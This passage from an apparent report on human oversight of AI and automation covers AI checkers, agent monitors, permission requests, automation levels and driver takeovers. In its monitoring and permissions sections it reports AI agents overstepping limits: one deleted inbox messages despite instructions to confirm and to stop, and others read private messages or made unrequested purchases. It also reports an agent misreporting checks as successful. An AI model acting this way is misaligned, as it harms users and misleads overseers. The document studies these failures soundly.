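McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Contractors who read the critiques found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24 percent of the answers the critic flagged. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6 percent of the supposedly flawless answers that poorly. The comparison is imperfect because the 24 percent covers only flagged answers, but the critic clearly found faults that people had missed. Checking the highest-scoring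 critiques first raised the chance of finding a real problem, which further supports ordering the queue by likelihood.

Later models are much better at finding bugs, so these catch rates are out of date. The code samples were also short, and faults spread across many files may be harder to describe in a comment.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that people may defer to a persuasive critique even when it is wrong. The checker could instead gather evidence and leave the judgement to the overseer, as in hypothesis-driven support.

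Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of their checker's display, using the sentences the checker was least confident about. Only one version made people significantly more accurate overall. It showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the checker's reasoning or verdict.

| Shown to raters | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
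| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The quotations helped when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. People's ability to tell the checker's wrong verdicts from its right ones rose from about 0.85 to 1.18 on the signal detection measure d′ (calculated from the table). Adding reasoning and a verdict made people follow the checker more often whether it was right or wrong, which cancelled out the benefit. The quotations may have remained useful because a checker can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

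By a later round, the same pool of workers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy over all sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Search results and quotations no longer helped them significantly, and a display with the checker's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that introduces a checker for new staff should therefore test it again once they have gained experience.

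### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Evidence may be less useful when people already know the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

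Participants were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what people already believe. Someone who confirms one claim in an answer may take it as support for the conclusion, even when the mistake is elsewhere.

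The lists were also weak, as experts judged that only about 40 percent of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert. One list had a Lojban phrase at only medium priority, with a note that the AI seemed confident about it, which is poor guidance for finding confident errors.

Ten other people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but it shows that a skilled researcher could find many of the errors.

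In another experiment, 192 people discussed questions with an older OpenAI model. Showing them arguments for both possible answers did not make them more accurate overall. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, but this result came from an unplanned analysis. An overseer may therefore benefit from a checker that gives arguments against the AI's answer as well as for it, particularly where the AI's errors would be serious.

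### Searching a trace for decisions the user never saw

People cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A checker could search the agent's trace and point the overseer to the few decisions that matter.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested this with AgentMonBench, a set of software tasks for AI models acting as monitors. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

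- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to find the choices in the code that the description no longer covered. One such choice is how to score unanswered questions in a test, which can change who comes top.
- In SilentSwap, they changed what the code did without making its existing tests fail. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might accept similar ones.
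- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision that the user should have been asked about, such as a clean-up that could delete saved data.

Sun and colleagues also developed software that groups the agent's actions with the requests that led to them and the results that followed, and links each group to the original record. They tested three of the models on 50 sessions that contained a decision worth reporting to the user and 50 that did not. The table shows how the models did with this software. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The final column also assumes that 2 percent of sessions need an alarm, which is an invented figure.

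| Monitor | Sessions correctly flagged | Sessions needlessly flagged | d′ | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 0.56 | 2% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 0.73 | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 1.09 | 6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest hit rate but flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 was the best at telling the sessions apart, but it missed almost half of the decisions and would produce about 15 false alarms for every correct one. The grouping software raised the hit rate in all nine comparisons across the three parts of the benchmark and lowered the false alarm rate in eight. With only 50 sessions of each kind, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

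When the monitors failed to identify the right decision in a real session, they always had the relevant part of the record in their input but did not recognise its importance. By contrast, most of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* who missed a silent defect never obtained any evidence of it. A monitor that found passages for a person to interpret might therefore combine the strengths of both, but Sun and colleagues did not test human overseers.

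They did try their software with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks adapted from known failures. In one, the agent's checks of an outside service passed because they reused a stored response. Without the review software, the agent reported that the checks had succeeded, but with it, the agent disclosed that it had not made a live request. The researchers ran each task only once with the software and once without, so the cases illustrate what a review can catch but not how often it would.

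### When the checker has the same blind spot

A second check adds less protection when both checks fail on the same errors. Suppose an overseer who reads every output misses a share m₁ of the errors, and an AI checker misses a share m₂. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In a hypothetical case, the overseer misses 30 percent of 200 errors and the checker misses 10 percent. If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 3 percent of the errors, or 6, get past both. If r is 0.3, about 7 percent, or 14, get past both, and a designer who multiplied the two miss rates would then expect fewer than half as many errors as actually get through.

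The risk is greater when the checker and the system it checks have a common origin. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the lists for checking them. A checker from another company may help, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Human reviewers can also share blind spots. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which studies people looking for abnormal blood cells, points out that reviewers who all see few abnormal cases may develop the same bias, so adding more reviewers may not cancel it out. A second look by the same person is not independent of the first, either. In an experiment in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who saw an image twice missed the same target both times almost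 twice as often as expected by chance.

Tests with seeded errors can miss a blind spot that the checker shares with the AI, because people usually plant different mistakes from those the AI makes. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs differed from natural ones. Suppose the checker in the first example catches 90 percent of planted errors, but 8 of the system's 20 real errors come from a shared blind spot, and the checker catches only a quarter of those 8. It would flag about 13 of the 20 errors, instead of the 18 expected from the test.

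Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the checker information that the first system did not use, such as test results, source documents or a log of an agent's actions. McAleese and colleagues note that models have corrected their own answers more successfully with outside information than without it.

Random re-reading, which the safety officer already uses for accepted scans, can also expose a shared blind spot, but it is slow. At the strict setting, there would be only one error per 200 unflagged outputs on average, so finding a pattern could take weeks. The officer can learn faster by sampling more heavily from the kinds of output for which the error-and-cue table lists no cue independent of the AI.

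## Setting and changing the level of automation

Alarms and AI checkers help a radiologist decide which outputs to examine, but she still makes every diagnosis. Her hospital could also let the AI tool close some cases itself. The level of automation is how much of a task a system does without a person's decision or approval. A higher level saves staff time, but it gives people fewer chances to catch errors, and they may also become worse at catching them.

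### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage.

| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The radiologist opens the images she wants | Software selects the images she sees |
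| Analysing | Software measures a region she has marked | Software gives a probability of haemorrhage |
| Deciding | Software lists possible next steps | Software picks one |
| Acting | The radiologist sends the report | Software sends the report and closes the case |

At the levels in between, software can recommend an action, act once a person approves, act unless a person objects in time, or act and report afterwards. The choice between approval and objection matters most when the overseer is busy. An interruption delays the report if it needs the radiologist's approval, but lets a wrong report go out if she has five minutes to object.

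Under the model, designers should judge each choice first by its effects on the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the system's reliability and the harm a wrong decision could do. Automating the early stages can hide errors, which is easy to overlook because a person still makes the decision. If software selects the images, for example, the radiologist can't see the ones it left out.

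### What more automation gains and costs

The main evidence on raising the level of automation comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It combines 18 experiments, most of them with students, that compared at least two degrees of automation in simulated work such as aviation and process control. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 means that every increase in automation raised the outcome being measured, and −1 means that every increase lowered it.

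| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it stopped. The researchers found no medium level that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

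The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action, with an average tau of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This may be because people who choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation. However, the results for each experiment suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so it is plausible but not well established that designers should take extra care when automation starts choosing the action.

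A breakdown is also a visible failure, because the person knows that the automation has stopped. The results for situation awareness are more relevant to silent errors, since that measure included following wrong advice and failing to act when the automation gave no alert. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

An experiment on combat flying gives some support for leaving the final decision to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the weapon release than when the computer controlled that too.

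These results may not transfer to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to another automation researcher, doubt that anyone can use them to predict performance in a complex system, where parts interact in unforeseen ways. They prefer to develop design principles from research in such settings. Even in routine use, the benefits vary. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated cars found about the same mental workload as in manual driving. A hospital should therefore test a proposed level of automation with its own staff, including on cases where the tool is wrong.

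### Letting the system change its own level

A fixed level of automation may suit a quiet night but not a busy one. With adaptive automation, the system changes its own level during use. It repeatedly takes measurements, changes the level when a measurement triggers it, and gives notice of the change.

In an invented example, a radiologist's software counts the scans waiting to be read. When there are more than 20, it starts drafting reports for her to approve and displays a message saying so. Once the queue is short again, she goes back to writing the reports herself. If the software used 20 as the limit in both directions, the level of automation would change every few minutes when the queue hovered around 20. Starting to draft above 20 and stopping below 10 would avoid this.

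Lowering the level of automation again is as important as raising it. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the person's workload within a suitable range. Too little work can be as dangerous as too much, because the person's attention slips and they lose track of the situation.

A system that adapts to workload takes over most when the overseer has the least time to check its work. At busy times, it is therefore safer to automate chores, such as finding a patient's earlier scans, than diagnoses.

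Designers can use several kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The hospital installs a new scanner, so radiologists read every scan in full | Simple and predictable | Nobody foresaw the event |
| Performance | An overseer misses several seeded errors | Measures the skill that matters | Reacts only after performance has dropped |
| Workload | More than 20 scans are waiting | Easy to measure | A short queue of hard cases looks like light work |
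| Physiology | The overseer's heart rate rises | Continuous, without interrupting the work | Coffee or a flight of stairs has the same effect |
| Model uncertainty | The tool's confidence in a result is low | Works separately for each case | Misses errors the tool is confident about |

Physiological triggers are the most doubtful for catching silent errors. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* tested heart rate as a trigger alongside performance. But a person's heart rate can change when they aren't missing errors, and in *Looks Fine to Me*, heart-rate data did not reliably indicate missed defects.

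Changing the level of automation in response to performance requires data on known errors. The rate at which people override the tool is not a safe substitute. For example, if the tool gained authority whenever radiologists had accepted several hundred results in a row, the system might reduce human checking just when the radiologists had stopped looking for errors.

### A spell of manual work

Adaptive automation can also return tasks to people to keep them in practice. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while also watching an automated engine-monitoring system that sometimes failed.

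In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. A control group left the task to the automation throughout. All the groups were poor at detecting automation failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. After the period of manual control, both groups with adaptive automation detected significantly more failures than before.

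The manual spell may have refreshed participants' knowledge of how the engines behaved, or just reminded them to look. Either would be useful, but the benefit might last longer if it came from refreshed knowledge. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the spell, so it can't show whether one spell is enough for a week or a month. Giving manual spells only to poor performers would take less working time, but the employer would need a reliable way to identify them.

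A radiology department could do something similar by having each radiologist read a few scans per shift without the tool. This would keep them in practice and give the safety officer judgements that the tool had not influenced. The department would need to schedule this for a quiet period, since taking the tool away during a rush could harm patients.

Later work let both the system and the operator set the level of automation. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a design in which the system normally chose the level, but operators could override it when they saw a need and had time. The researchers compared this design with fixed levels, purely adaptive automation and operator-chosen levels in simulated robotic-arm tasks. The combined design improved performance, which fits the paper's view that neither the system nor the operator should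 choose alone.

### Letting the person change the level

With adaptable automation, the person changes the level. A radiologist might turn off an AI tool's suggestions for a patient with an unusual implant because she has information about the case that the software lacks. She also knows which level she chose, at least at the time, and the system can't unexpectedly take a task away from her.

Having users change the level of automation adds to their work. A radiologist with 30 scans waiting may not stop to adjust settings, even though that is when she most needs help. She may also turn the automation up on a busy night and never turn it back down. To change the level sensibly, she has to notice that her performance is slipping, which tired people may not do.

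Adaptive and adaptable automation can both cause mode confusion, where a person believes the system is at one level when it is at another. Adaptive automation makes this more likely because the system can change the level while the person is looking elsewhere. With adaptable automation, people can forget a setting they chose hours ago, or not know about one that a colleague chose on the previous shift. Mode confusion can let an error go unnoticed if the overseer expects the system to request approval when it is set to act without asking.

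A person using an AI agent may never have set the mode at all. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. She had given it an instruction in ordinary language, not changed a setting that software enforces. An interface that accepts such instructions should show whether anything enforces them.

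A mode's name may not help much, because "assisted" and "automatic" can mean different things in different products. The overseer can better predict what the system will do from a label such as "sends reports without asking you". The designer could also require the overseer to confirm any increase in the level of automation and have higher levels expire at the end of a shift or task. Lowering the level should need no confirmation, so that someone who is worried about the system can restrict it at once. The next section covers the timing problems that arise when control of a task changes hands partway through.

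### Sending the right cases to people

The level of automation can also change from one case to the next. In case routing, software decides which cases a person reviews, how many people review each one, or both. Researchers call it deferral when an AI system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The loop is the same as before, except that it measures the case rather than the overseer.

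Suppose that 1,000 cases contain 50 AI errors, and that staff can review 200 cases and recognise every error they see. If they choose cases at random, they will find about 10 errors. If software ranks the cases by risk and the top 200 contain 60 percent of the errors, staff who review those 200 will find 30.

| | Random choice | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 reviewed cases | 10 | 30 |
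| Share of reviewed cases that are wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Errors among the other 800 cases | 40 | 20 |
| Share of unreviewed cases that are wrong | 5% | 2.5% |

The ranking triples the number of errors found without extra work. It also makes errors more common in the cases people read, which should weaken the tendency to miss rare ones. But nobody sees the 20 errors lower on the list. If the ranking uses the AI's own confidence, most of these are errors it made with high confidence, and the staff may never learn that they exist.

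A small random sample would reveal errors that the ranking misses. Out of every 1,000 cases, the staff could review the top 180 and 20 chosen at random from the other 820. If the 20 ranked cases that the sample replaces contain one error, the staff would miss that error but find about half an error, on average, in the sample. They would therefore find about half an error fewer per 1,000 cases.

After ten batches, the staff would have sampled 200 low-ranked cases and found about five errors. They could then estimate that about 2.5 percent of unreviewed cases are wrong, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If the ranking became useless, a sample of this size would contain about ten errors. More importantly, the staff could find out what the errors have in common and change the ranking. Mixing the sampled cases into the queue without labels would stop reviewers from treating them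 as safe.

The ranking should also account for harm. A case with a 4 percent chance of an error that would do 50 units of harm has an expected harm of 2 units. A case with a 30 percent chance of an error that would do 5 units of harm has an expected harm of 1.5 units, so it should rank lower, even though it is far more likely to contain an error.

The MASAI trial tested routing in breast screening with more than 100,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

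This reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and the share of women they recalled needlessly was almost the same (1.5 and 1.4 percent). The extra cancers could have included slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening.

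The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to establish that the rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher, and it did. Screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group.

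MASAI is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment because it followed real patients long enough for missed cancers to be discovered. It supports removing the second reader from lower-risk cases, but not removing the only reader, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial also introduced routing together with scores and marks. Routing explains the saving in work, but the scores and marks may explain much of the rise in cancers found, so a hospital that copied only the routing might not get the same result.

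### When an agent asks for permission

AI agents often use a simple form of routing, in which they carry out some actions alone and ask the user to approve others, such as running a command or deleting a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the user then has to oversee the agent while also doing their own work. Repeated requests can cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

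Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones may be worse. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

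About three-quarters of practitioners said they looked more closely at an agent's requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee who was wary of deletions described an agent that asked to delete the whole C drive. More than half of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data or full control of the machine. Some interviewees were more relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage.

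Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its permission requests. This sounds like proof of fatigue, but it depends on how many requests deserve refusal. In Yan's experiment, described below, people who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the actions that went beyond their instructions and 6 percent of those that the task required. That is a d′ of about 1.8. If only one request in 100 went too far (an invented figure), people with exactly these rates would approve:

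0.99 × 0.94 + 0.01 × 0.40 ≈ 0.93, or 93%

Users who had stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of action and approved 94 percent of all requests would have almost the same overall approval rate. A developer who wants to know whether users still read the requests has to measure separately how often they refuse bad ones, for example by deliberately inserting some.

### Rules written in advance

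A user could avoid most permission requests by deciding in advance what the agent may do. Yan tested this in a preregistered experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

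One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions itself and passed ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

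| | Approve every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 32. The difference from model review was about 14 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time over the 18 actions.

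The rules themselves caused little of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. In this group, 148 cases of overreach went ahead, 133 because the participant approved them and only 15 because of an "allow" rule. Every request to access private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate request, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

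The reason people with rules approved more is less clear. Some of the wariest participants had chosen "never" and so received fewer requests, which would raise the approval rate among those who were asked. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the 40 percent of overreach blocked already includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already taken precautions. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so users' satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

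The experiment has important limits. Participants had no real money or messages at stake and took about 11 minutes. Yan recruited part of the rules group later, without random assignment. The deficit was similar in the original random sample, but only 16 people in that sample wrote rules. The four categories may also have been so broad that people had little choice but "ask". For example, a single rule for spending can't allow an agent to pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass.

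The conditions also favoured the model review, because it referred every case of overreach to the user. In a test Yan cites, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

A firm rule also depends on software that recognises which actions it covers. Yan built a system in which a language model sorted an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In tests with simulated "never" rules, the system failed to block 14 percent of the prohibited tools and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the failures to 11 percent but raised needless interruptions to 7 percent. The model was confident in most of the remaining failures, so a "never" rule needs other protection, such as an agent account that cannot access the relevant files.

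### Asking less often and more usefully

If each request takes attention, a designer should ask only where an answer is likely to prevent harm. If an agent makes 120 requests a day and eight of them concern actions that can't be undone, asking only about those eight would remove 93 percent of the interruptions. But whether an action can be undone is a poor test on its own. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98 percent said they were more willing to grant read-only access, yet an agent that reads private messages may pass them on, and the information can't then be made private again.

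An approval request should describe the particular action. One interviewee approved a request expecting one thing, and the agent did another. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible and distinguishing what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. They also want users to be able to refuse an entire approach. If a developer can refuse only one command for deleting a database, the agent may look for another with the same effect.

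Salerno and colleagues describe a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. Checking early gives people a chance to correct a mistake before later steps depend on it, although the participants' preference does not show that they caught more errors.

Yan proposes showing people, while they write a rule, which actions it would cover and how often it would interrupt them. The system could also suggest narrower rules based on past decisions. For example, after a user has approved several messages to one colleague, it might offer to allow messages to that person but keep asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. The system should therefore show the approvals behind a suggested rule and apply the rule only after the user accepts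 it.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with an undo option afterwards. This would let routine work continue without a click for every step. But an inattentive user would consent by doing nothing, so the designer would need to test how many bad actions people stop before the countdown ends.

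## Handing control from the system to a person

A handover is a transfer of control between an automated system and a person, in either direction. A countdown before an AI agent acts is a small example, and it works only if the user can understand the action before the time runs out. Understanding the situation in time is much harder in a car or an aircraft, where the person taking over may not have been following events and the vehicle keeps moving while they catch up.

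### The steps of a handover

Consider a car that drives itself on the motorway while its driver reads. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings that the software relies on, so the driver has to take over.

| Step | In the car | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that a limit is near | Software recognises that the markings end ahead | It notices only when the markings have gone |
| Warn | The car sounds an alarm and vibrates the seat | The driver misses a light on the dashboard |
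| Give context | The display reads "Roadworks in 600 m, right lane closed" | The driver knows that something is wrong but not what |
| Rebuild situation awareness | The driver checks the road, the mirrors and the speed | The driver acts before finishing |
| Transfer authority | The driver takes over the steering and pedals | Both steer, or neither does |
| Confirm | The display shows that the driver is in control | The driver thinks the car is still steering |
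| Fall back if nobody responds | The car stops in a safe place | There is no safe place to stop |

Separating the steps of a handover helps a designer find the one that needs work. A louder alarm helps a driver who missed the warning, but not one who heard it and can't tell what the problem is.

The handover first requires the software to detect that it has reached a limit. If it doesn't, the driver gets no warning and may be reading a book when the error occurs.

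### The time budget

A safe handover has to satisfy this condition:

Time until the limit > time to notice + understand + decide + act + time the fallback needs

The fallback time, which the car needs to stop itself, must be added to the driver's response time because the car starts braking only after the driver has had a chance to respond. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second, so a ten-second warning covers about 361 metres. If the driver does nothing and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. The warning therefore has to start at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the roadworks. If the car brakes half as hard, the total distance rises to about 690 metres.

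A car's sensors may not detect a hazard early enough to give the driver ten seconds to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways at up to 130 km/h. At that speed, their sensors must detect what is at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds. If the car first detects a stationary lorry at that distance, it has to brake by itself because it can't wait for a driver who is reading. A ten-second handover is realistic only when the car can predict the need for it without relying on its view of the road, for example from a map that shows where the motorway ends.

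### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the best summary of driver response times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the event itself if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean across 520 group averages was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres. The group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

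The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Holding a device such as a phone, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Looking at something else with hands free, compared with no other task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
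| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| A warning, compared with none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no other task | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |
| A warning the driver could anticipate, compared with one they could not | −0.54 s | Five studies or fewer |

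Designers have good reason to use sound or vibration as well as a light, even though few studies directly compared the combination with a light alone. The figure for handheld devices is harder to act on, because a car can turn off a film on its own screen but drivers have to put down their phones themselves.

Drivers took back control one second faster the second time they had to do it, so experiments with repeated takeovers can make people look quicker than they would be on the road. A driver who has to take over only twice a year is always almost as unpractised as a first-timer.

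Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers who had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds took over in 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds on average. In another study, drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. People seem to use some of the time they have. A short takeover time in an urgent test therefore shows how fast people can react when they must, but it doesn't show how much time they need to take over well.

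Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers took, and those drivers matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions are outliers. In the study with the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation of takeover time was 9.3 seconds. Individual times also tended to vary more where the average was longer. A designer who allows only the average time would give a large share of drivers too little time to take over.

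### Hands on the wheel before understanding

Takeover time ends when the driver acts, whether or not they understand what is happening. In the meta-analysis, holding a phone slowed people down considerably, but a mentally demanding task had no significant effect. Groups with such a task averaged 2.60 seconds, compared with 2.78 seconds for the others. A driver deep in thought can apparently take the wheel as fast as anyone else, perhaps before understanding the situation. The groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

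Steering provides more direct evidence. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control. A driver can therefore be in control of the car for half a minute before steering steadily, although unsteady steering does not necessarily mean that the driver misunderstands the situation.

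Drivers who respond quickly may take over badly. One of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, covering 11 studies, concluded that drivers with more time took over later but better, and that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. A second review, of 17 studies, suggested that ten seconds was adequate. A designer who compares two warnings only by how soon people touch the wheel may choose the one that startles them into braking without checking their mirrors. A test should also record where drivers looked, whether they chose the right manoeuvre and how well they drove over the next minute.

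### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 requires most of these steps. The car must warn the driver with a visual signal and with sound, vibration or both, and must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel. It must also shut down any films or games on its built-in displays. Within four seconds, the time a car at 130 km/h takes to travel 144 metres, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel.

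The car keeps driving during the warning. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts slowing to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the warning began. If the car or its automation has a severe failure, it may start slowing at once. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², and it turns on its hazard lights.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is able to respond. The car must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it demands a takeover. A sleeping driver should therefore trigger this procedure before the car reaches a limit.

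Taking hold of the wheel ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can still override the automation by steering, or by using the pedals while holding the wheel. The attentiveness check is sensible because a driver can hold the wheel without understanding the situation, but it only partly solves that problem, since a driver can look straight at a closed lane without recognising it.

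The weakest step is giving the driver context. The picture of hands on a wheel shows the driver what to do, but explanatory text is optional, so a car could comply without displaying that there are roadworks ahead or which lane is closed.

The UN has since adopted rules for a wider range of vehicles, including those with no driver to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the adoption to 24 June 2026 and reports that manufacturers must make a documented case that their system is safe. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. Systems that need one must verify that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must put itself into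 a "mitigated risk condition".

That term is rightly more cautious than "safe state", because a car stopped in a live motorway lane is still in danger. Some details are unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal to delete an explanatory passage because the drafting group had not fully explored how fallback would differ between the two kinds of system.

### Warning early or late

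An early warning gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary. In an invented example, a car that warns 20 seconds ahead issues ten warnings per 1,000 kilometres, of which four prove necessary. If it warns only five seconds ahead, it can judge the road better and issues five warnings, including the same four. The early setting gives six unnecessary warnings instead of one, which could cause alarm fatigue, but the late setting gives a distracted driver too little time to respond to the four necessary ones.

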